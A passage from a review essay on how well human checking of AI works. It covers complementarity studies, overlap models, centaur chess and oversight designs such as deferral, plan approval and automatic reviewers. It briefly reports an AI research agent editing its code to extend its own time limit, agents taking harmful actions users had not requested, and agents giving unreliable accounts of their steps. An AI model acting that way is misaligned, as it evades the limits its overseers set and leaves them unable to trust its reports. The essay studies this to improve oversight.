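Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Some employees built an agent to sort other agents' requests, and some gave their agents performance reviews. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though the company's growth accounts for part of that increase.

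This agrees with the argument against the substitution myth, since the agents took over tasks and people acquired different ones. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, 27% of the work they did with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly finds that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around it. Companies that tried Claude and gave it up might have reported something different.

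The agents also managed attention badly. One engineer compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to Klein and colleagues' challenges, because an agent without a good model of what the engineer is doing can't judge when to interrupt. Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck, but Hochstein notes that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The business may lose nothing when an agent waits for someone to think.

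The report contains much less about whether people remained in control. Its most relevant finding, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), is that programmers deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. That is reassuring about the mistakes people noticed, but the figure doesn't include unnoticed mistakes, and there could be more of those with so much output going unread. The comparison of output, between 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who hadn't, also has a weakness. The researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption wasn't random.

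Hiring changed too. Junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and managers valued judgement and autonomy more than technical expertise. This hiring follows from dividing work by the strengths of people and machines, since agents do well-defined tasks and senior people have judgement. But a list of current strengths leaves out the shortage of senior people that could follow years later.

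### Too many stories, too few predictions?

The joint cognitive systems approach relies heavily on case studies, usually chosen because something went wrong. Autopilots compensate for small disturbances on every flight, almost always without harm. Flight 006 shows that silent compensation can be dangerous, but not how often it is dangerous or how many accidents a better display would prevent. "Control" and "coordination" are also vague enough to describe almost any failure after the fact. Researchers using the approach could have predicted new work at Anthropic, but not how much, since a rise in meta-work to 12% or to 60% would have fitted equally well.

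Some of its supporters have made a similar complaint about mainstream human factors. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that popular concepts such as complacency merely relabel what they are supposed to explain, and that no result could refute them. Defenders of concepts such as situation awareness and trust in automation replied that many experiments measure them through people's behaviour, physiology and self-reports. The complaint is fair when an investigator concludes that a crew missed a warning "because of complacency", but it has less force against an experiment that compares how often people check a machine with how often it errs. The lumberjack effect, whatever its weaknesses, also gave Jamieson and Skraaning a prediction specific enough to dispute.

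Supporters of the approach can reply that complex work is hard to test in controlled experiments. An experiment holds conditions steady and usually lasts an hour or two, but supporters want to know what happens when conditions change and people have had months to adapt. No airline will randomly assign crews to a display that might hide a failing engine. These limits are good reasons to study cases, and without case studies researchers might never have thought to test silent compensation. But they don't justify the lack of numbers where a test would be cheap and safe, as it would be in most offices that use AI agents.

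The robot competition was a workable compromise. DARPA varied the positions of objects and the stiffness of the valve without warning the teams, then scored how well each team coped with conditions it hadn't prepared for. A company could test its payments office the same way, by changing the format of some test invoices without notice and counting how many wrong payments the clerk and the agent let through.

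## When do a person and an AI together beat either alone?

To tell whether the clerk and the agent do better together than either would alone, the company needs to know how many wrong payments they let through together and how many each would have let through alone. Experiments that measure all three can test for complementarity, which many researchers call synergy.

### Systems tested from 2020 to 2023

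A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. On average, the team did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is augmentation. But it did worse than whichever member was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no complementarity on average.

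The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the team beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One group of researchers found both patterns using the same interface and equally accurate AI. People classified bird pictures better than the AI did, and together they reached the 90% accuracy mentioned in the first section. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, barely better than guessing. Together they were right 69% of the time, so by overruling the AI, people introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 reviews.

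Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. That decision mattered in over 95% of the systems, where the person saw the AI's output and then had the final say. The idea is plausible because someone who can't recognize a fake review will struggle to tell when the AI has misjudged one, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

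The kind of task mattered too. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions between fixed options, where the team did worse than its better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the team did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work often includes routine parts that a person can hand to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

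The review therefore mostly covers cases where an AI gives advice that a person may ignore. It leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. Its baseline is also slightly unfair to teams, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good the better member is.

### What newer models changed

The average has barely changed in the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of their better member working alone by 0.35. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research doesn't show whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance.

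Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, as the earlier review suggested they might. But this is a correlation across very different experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably includes few tests of the newest models.

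*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports more encouraging results, using data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, got 71% alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% alone, yet it still raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

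Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On average, those teams had also done better than either the person or the AI alone. But the gains came almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. The AI's error rate therefore limits how well such a team can do, and the team's average score is little evidence of whether the person would catch a failure.

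Conversation may explain the difference, because a person who can ask questions can find out what an answer depends on. However, the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. Conversation also gives the model several attempts at a question, so a fairer test would compare the team with a model that gets several attempts alone. Both language models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and a person who could improve on GPT-4o's answers may be unable to improve on those of its successors.

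The study also found that working well with AI is partly a separate skill from solving problems alone. At least 38% of the variation in that skill was unrelated to how well people did alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew tended to collaborate better with it, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves. An employer who chooses reviewers only by how well they work alone could overlook some of the best ones.

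### Why teams fall short of their better member

Combining a person and an AI can help only if they sometimes give different answers. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces useful differences to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, or they may process the same information differently. In one experiment, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, while people saw its estimate and a photograph of the house. In another, people and AI models with different strengths classified the same images. In both experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone.

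But people can have useful information and still combine it badly with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value the AI adds minus a penalty for using it badly. The value added is how much a perfect reasoner with all of the person's knowledge would gain from seeing the AI's answer. If the penalty is larger than the value added, the person would do better without the AI.

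Combining a person and an AI can add a lot of value even when neither is much use alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, because healthy patients are far more common. If both examine the patient, rely on different evidence, and flag the disease, the chance is 83%.

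Now suppose the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always sees the same things in it. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. But a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake of counting shared evidence twice "correlation neglect."

How much harm it does depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If an AI relies on ten clues and the doctor knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant within a field as AI improves. A better AI draws more clues from the same pool of records, so it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportion as before.

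#### Low, medium and high overlap

Let *p* be the amount of information the person has, *a* the amount the AI has, and *b* the background knowledge that both start with. (Technically these are precisions, the inverse of the variance.) Let *λ* be the overlap. The expected squared errors are then:

- Person alone: 1/(b + p)
- AI alone: 1/(b + a)
- Person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + p + a

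The first part of the team's error is what it would be if the person and the AI really had independent information. The second part is the cost of the overlap. Amin and colleagues draw their graphs with *b* and *p* both equal to 1, so an AI with *a* = 1 is exactly as well informed as the person. With those inputs, their formulas give:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
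|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | *a* below 1.55 | *a* above 1.55 |
| Medium (0.67) | *a* below 0.68 | *a* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *a* above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | *a* below 1 | Never | *a* above 1 |

When a person and an AI have little information in common, most of what even a weak AI provides is new to the person, so the two together do better than either alone. This holds until the AI is about one and a half times as well informed as the person.

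When the person's and the AI's information overlap moderately, a weak AI makes the team do worse than the person alone. The AI mostly repeats what the person already thinks, and the person takes this for confirmation. As the AI improves, it adds enough new information to outweigh this double-counting, and the team does better than either alone. This holds only for a narrow range of AI ability, because the AI alone outperforms the team soon after it outperforms the person.

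When overlap between the person and the AI is high, the team never outperforms the better of the two working alone. A hospital in this position should have the doctor decide alone until the AI is better, and then hand the decision over to the AI.

#### Does automation always win in the end?

In this model, the AI alone eventually does better than the person and the AI together, as long as the AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting the overlap between its knowledge and theirs. As the AI improves, its answer includes more of what the person knows, so the person should give their own opinion less weight and count only the part that the AI lacks. Someone who neglects the overlap gives their whole opinion full weight, which makes a good answer worse.

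In the model, the AI alone never does better than a person who perfectly combines its information with their own, because that person can always leave the AI's answer unchanged. They improve the answer whenever they know something that the AI doesn't.

The improvement can be very small, though. In the low-overlap case, if the AI is twice as well informed as the person, its answer includes nine tenths of what the person knows. The expected error is 0.333 for the AI alone, 0.363 for a team that neglects the overlap, and 0.331 for a perfect team. Perfect teamwork reduces the error by about half a percent, which may not justify paying the person's salary.

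An AI may also never pass the team, because it may run out of records to learn from and stop improving first. New data sources can also change how much the AI's information overlaps with people's. If a hospital installs cameras in its wards, for example, its AI may start to get information that only the nurses had before.

The medium-overlap case resembles the pattern in the 2024 review, because the team stops being best at about the point where the AI overtakes the person. But this resemblance doesn't test whether overlap explains the pattern. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research, and correlation neglect is only one way to misuse advice. The people who judged hotel reviews may instead have been too confident in their ability to spot a fake.

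People can also learn, but most experiments give them little chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with complementarity when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. That makes sense, because until people learn which answers were wrong, an explanation sounds equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. If feedback does teach people when to rely on the AI, the AI would have to perform better before automation beat the combination.

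### What a second checker adds

Anthropic's experiment with the planted dangerous command allows a simple calculation of what a person adds to a machine. The testers and the automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 commands separately. Anthropic reports how many each blocked and how many only one of them blocked, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Machine blocked | Machine allowed | Total |
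|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either can veto a command, the person and the machine together catch 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the machine alone. These figures don't account for false alarms.

Both assumptions favour the team. If either member can veto, the team can't catch fewer dangerous commands than its better member does, so the 0.6 points don't measure how well people and machines cooperate. A second veto also causes more false alarms, because the team blocks every safe command that either member wrongly rejects. The experiment didn't count these false alarms because it planted only dangerous commands. The calculation also assumes that people would check as carefully if they knew that a machine was checking too, which research on complacency gives reason to doubt.

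The testers and the machine tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the machine blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the machine's 116 misses instead of 6, but the combined catch rate would still have been only 90.5%. The bigger problem was that the testers caught so few commands overall. Reviewers who caught half of the machine's misses would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%.

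Catching six more commands could still be worthwhile if each catch prevented a disaster, but the counts don't measure how serious those commands were. The company would also have to pay people to read every prompt.

### What happened in chess

People have cited chess both as proof that humans will always have something to add and as proof that they won't. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer, world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov (2010) described the aim in *The Chess Master and the Computer* as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

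Freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won one, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into particular positions, and concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a fast computer.

#### How far ahead were the teams?

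The tournament results fit the usual account that human-computer chess teams, nicknamed centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best programs from 2005 to 2008. But *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a data study, makes their lead look less certain. It used a later, stronger chess program to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams and a similar number by computers playing alone in the same years.

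The answer depends on the measure. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 best performances when the study counted how often players chose the move that the later program preferred. When the study measured how much players' mistakes weakened their positions, the teams didn't quite match the computers. Most of the best computer results on that measure came from a set of matches with longer time limits than the freestyle games, so the comparison may have been unfair to the teams. Either way, the evidence doesn't show that the teams had a large and clear lead, even in the period that people cite as the high point of human-machine teamwork.

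#### When the engines caught up

No single event marks the end of human-computer teams' lead in chess. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. Yet Kasparov said the same year that a team with the right operator could still beat the strongest computers. In 2024, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* that engines had for years been too strong for the old approach to make sense.

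The same post says that the human partner had mostly contributed by choosing which program to follow when several disagreed, and that a program now makes this choice too. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) simulated a team that combined a program that imitates human moves with a superhuman engine, and found that an ideal mixture of the two had high potential to beat either alone. Shoresh then trained a network with no chess expertise to recognize which partner had the advantage in a position, and it did this better than the expert. So a weaker player's moves can still help a much stronger one, but the team may not need a person to pick them out.

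Human skill in chess lost its value gradually. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cites a comparison of tournaments which found that ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once players had strong engines, while skill at choosing and tuning the engines began to matter. The review also explains that a person who still chooses individual moves becomes a liability as the engine improves, because they have fewer chances to correct it and just as many chances to spoil a good move.

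By 2023, people could add little to what engines did in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards, who wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

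A few years earlier, Edwards could still win by research. In one game, the top choice of the engines of the time left White a pawn ahead in a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for them to find. Against newer engines, the main hope of winning was slow manoeuvring. In one drawn game from the championship final, Edwards spent 37 moves getting the opponent to advance one pawn, then calculated that the next step of the plan would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would let the opponent claim a draw.

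Two opponents with similar engines may draw because both play almost perfectly, so those draws don't prove that the human players contributed nothing. To find out what the person adds, someone would have to enter the same engines without people and compare the results.

Chess also makes it unusually hard for a person to add anything to an AI's work, because both partners see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The person can contribute only by processing the same information differently, and that advantage shrinks as engines improve. But the clerk in the payments office knows about phone orders that even a more capable agent will miss unless somebody records them.

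## Which design features make human checking work better?

The clerk who knows about the phone orders still has to think of them when approving an invoice, and the design of the screen can make that more or less likely. Designers have tried showing the machine's reasons, making the person answer first, and sending people only the cases where they can help. A feature can raise people's average accuracy and still make them worse at noticing the machine's errors, so experiments need to report people's accuracy separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong.

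### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation helps a person find a faulty step in the machine's reasoning only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. For example, a clerk reviewing an invoice can quickly check the claim "this matches line 3 of order 4417", but checking "the amount is consistent with this supplier's history" takes as much work as judging the invoice from scratch.

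In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A chatbot's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What people saw | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
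| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers in every condition because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more whether or not the chatbot was right. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation undid most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers. People did better when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, as when the chatbot answered "yes" to a question about Brazil and then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million.

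Showing people arguments for and against an AI's answer might help more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to very hard science problems, half of them wrong. The published scores imply that people rejected about 53% of wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, 47% when they saw the answer alone, and 42% when they saw only arguments in favour. But each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so chance could explain the gaps. People who read the AI's full reasoning were also as accurate overall as those who saw both sides, because they accepted more of the right answers.

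A confidence score is meant to show people where to look. Even a perfectly accurate score may not be enough, as Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show with a simple model. A rational person accepts the AI's advice when

P(AI) ≥ P(person) − λ/(γ + β),

where the two probabilities are the chances of being right, λ is the effort of working the case out, γ is the reward for a right decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the clerk would be right 95% of the time after checking, the effort is worth 50 cents to them, and the reward and penalty add up to $4. The last term is then 12.5 points, so the clerk accepts any advice that is at least 82.5% likely to be right. If the screen shows 85%, they accept it, although checking would have been ten points more accurate. The designer has to make checking easier, or the employer has to make it matter more to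 the clerk. (In an experiment with 180 people, a bonus for independent correct answers on low-confidence cases reduced over-reliance.)

### Making the person answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing the screen so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions. People had to either make their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Their advice came from a simulated AI that was right three times out of four.

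When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing groups and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. But overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with plain explanations (56%), which implies that the forcing groups used good advice less. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly describes the wider research as showing that forcing reduces over-reliance without making people better at telling when to rely on the AI.

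Users' opinions were a poor guide to how well the design worked. Those who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more often, did worse when it was wrong. The benefit may not carry over to professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 4,000 payments would add 33 hours to the clerk's month, and deciding every payment before seeing the agent's answer would mean redoing the agent's work. Forcing suits occasional, important decisions better. The analysts in the farming trial mostly heard the agent's case before they had a view. They could have written down their own choice of method first in a minute or two.

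### Sending each case to the better judge

A system can handle the cases it is likely to get right and pass only the rest to a person for review. Researchers call this learning to defer.

Suppose the payments agent handles 1,000 invoices. It is sure about 900 and gets 882 of them right. It is unsure about the other 100 and gets 68 of them right, for a total of 950. The company could give the unsure ones to the clerk, who is right about 90% of invoices in general. But these are the smudged scans and odd orders, which are hard for the clerk too, so the company shouldn't count on the clerk getting 90 of them right and bringing the total to 972. If the clerk gets 75 right, the total is 957. If the clerk gets only 60 right, the total is 942, which is worse than the agent would have done alone.

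In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on a realistic task, checking 1,918 factual sentences from its Gemini model's replies. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for paid online raters when several voted on each sentence.

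The researchers gave raters the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The raters' accuracy fell to 71.3% on these sentences, but the AI's fell to 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave a combined accuracy of 89.3%, 1.6 points higher than the AI's alone. This result is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

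Deferral also misses the mistakes the AI makes confidently. Based on the figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them, more than half, were in sentences it did not pass to a person, so nobody checked them.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) was a larger but less successful attempt. It collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks, such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. People and the AI made different mistakes, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers compared 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of human help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

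The difficulty was telling when the AI was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 73% of the time. The DeepMind system may have done better because it had 50 attempts at a single kind of task from which to measure its confidence. Before using deferral, a company should test on its own cases whether its people outperform the AI on the ones the AI would hand over.

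### Approving a plan instead of each command

An agent that asks the user to approve its plan interrupts them once, before it does any work. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users look at plans more closely.

Users may pay more attention to plans than to individual commands, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users disliked 3% of individual steps, they would find at least one they disliked in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without paying any more attention to each step. To compare attention, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in commands and count how many faults users caught in each.

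In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The plans for three of the tasks contained an error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

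People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than the control group. Users nevertheless found the what-if version more helpful. In the paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. That analysis also reverses which tasks were easier, so a labelling mistake may explain the conflicting results. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the study only weakly supports either prompt.

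An agent also may not follow a good plan. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nobody who had approved a plan to run the experiments would have expected that. Plan approval helps catch misunderstandings early, but the riskiest actions still need a check when the agent takes them.

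### Fewer prompts, for the actions that matter

A designer can choose those actions by applying the earlier break-even calculation to each kind of payment. The figures below are invented, and a check again catches nine out of ten errors:

| Payment | Chance it is wrong | Loss after any refund | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual electricity bill | 1 in 10,000 | $50 | Half a cent |
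| New supplier | 1 in 500 | $1,000 | $1.80 |
| Changed bank details | 1 in 50 | $5,000 | $90 |

Whether a mistaken payment can be reversed affects the third column. The electricity company will refund an overpayment, but a thief who sent false bank details won't. Since each human check costs 50 cents, the company making the payments should drop the prompt for payments like the electricity bill and keep it for the others.

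The automatic reviewer that replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts uses a similar ranking. According to Anthropic, it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

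Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This evidence comes from real work, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how carefully people answer the few prompts that remain, which is what designers would most want to know.

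Any ranking can be wrong. If the designer puts a dangerous action on the routine list, the clerk never sees it, so someone should still review a random sample of the routine payments.

### AI that helps people check

An AI can also help people check another system's work by looking for faults or collecting evidence. An early example was CriticGPT (2024), a model that looks for bugs in AI-written code. Jain and colleagues report that it did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

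Their own experiment compared nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker had passed on. One version showed only search results and quotations from web pages. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people using this version were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Versions that added the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A debate version, with one AI argument for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt, which is another reason to be cautious about presenting arguments on both sides.

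The combined system reached 91.3% on the whole set when several people voted on each deferred sentence with the evidence-only help. Each rating took about four minutes, so the extra two points took a lot of human time.

The gains also didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who were by then more practised, individuals' unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. This suggests that help designed for new employees may hinder them once they have experience.

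Shi and colleagues found a larger loss with a different kind of help. Claude Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, groups of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without this help and 20.6% with it. With help, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher on questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. They recognized 89.7% of AI agents' unsafe plans without help and 81.2% with it. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

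To apply the DeepMind result, the payments agent could show the invoice, the order and the supplier's last confirmed bank details together, without adding that everything looks fine.

### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

Experiments like these give people a question and a place to answer it, but researchers in the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied first had to work out what to look at. The researchers tested AI agents on ordinary analysis tasks. Passi and Singh use the researchers' experience to discuss steering agents before the work, watching them during it, and checking their work afterwards.

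A team found that an agent had used one fruit fly to represent the whole group, but only because they reconstructed the agent's steps afterwards. An agent's own account of its steps is a poor substitute because it is often incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it.

Their example of watching during the work is a simple graph. One task was to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, he could see within seconds that something had gone wrong, without reading the agent's log. But the graph couldn't reveal every mistake. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The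 graph still looks plausible even though each label describes the wrong moment.

The team had to decide how much to tell the agent when steering it. With short instructions, the agent had to guess the method and did slightly worse. Long instructions supplied the intermediate steps, but they cost more to run and required a scientist to write out much of the solution. One team member worried that they would then be testing their own instructions rather than the agent.

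These observations come from one laboratory, without counts of how many errors each practice caught. They still show how much the useful checks depended on knowledge of flies. A general-purpose dashboard wouldn't include the leg graph, for example, unless a biologist asked for it.

### Three months of overseeing a teaching assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant served 159 students. Besides their normal teaching, the tutors each reviewed at least five of its conversations with students a week and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved.

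The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the job repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers added several features to the interface and, for the only time, used the tutors' feedback to change the assistant's instructions. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for discussing odd ones with each other. Some had already been sharing odd conversations privately.

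The tutors still rarely saw any effect of their work, because the assistant didn't keep changing in response to it. They also still had no agreed standard. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. A better screen can show reviewers where they disagree, but the people running the course have to decide what the assistant should do.

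The study followed eight tutors for about three weeks on the new interface, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also didn't measure whether the tutors caught more mistakes after the changes. It is still useful because it lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off, which a one-hour online session can't do.

### Which features have evidence from real tasks?

| Feature | Where the evidence comes from | What it costs |
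|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Short online experiments | People like them, but accept more wrong answers |
| Answering first or waiting | Short online experiments, with a failure in psychiatric decisions | Time, and less use of good advice |
| Deferral | Online raters checking real chatbot replies; no average gain on eight other sets of tasks | Nobody sees the confident mistakes |
| Plan approval | Records of real use, and one online experiment with unclear results | Users may miss departures from the plan |
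| Fewer, ranked prompts | Records of real use, from the company that sells the agent | Nobody sees dangerous actions ranked as routine |
| Evidence without a verdict | Online raters checking real chatbot replies | Time, for a benefit that faded with practice |
| Filters and discussion between reviewers | Three months of real work by eight tutors | Unknown effect on accuracy |

Showing evidence without a verdict has the best support. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, although the people checking were paid online raters rather than employees responsible for the result. The case for ranked prompts rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Like deferral, they save the clerk time on most payments, and the clerk could use that time to examine evidence for the rest.

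Users' preferences are a bad way to choose between these designs. People preferred the what-if question that was worse at preventing over-reliance, and the people who most liked the meal-planning AI were the least likely to catch its mistakes. A company that surveys its staff about a new approval screen should also measure how many errors they catch with it.

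## Why does human checking cost more as AI becomes more reliable?

A company that measures how many errors its staff catch might also pay them for accuracy. Suppose the payments agent gets one payment in ten wrong. A clerk who approves everything is right 90% of the time, and one who catches half the errors is right 95% of the time, so an accuracy bonus would pay the second clerk noticeably more. If the agent improves to one error in 1,000, the same two clerks are right 99.9% and 99.95% of the time. The second clerk still reads as much as before but earns almost no more than the first.

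The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton School's publication Knowledge at Wharton. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Because of it, a company may give up on human checking even where a person and an AI together would produce the best results.

### Paying for accuracy

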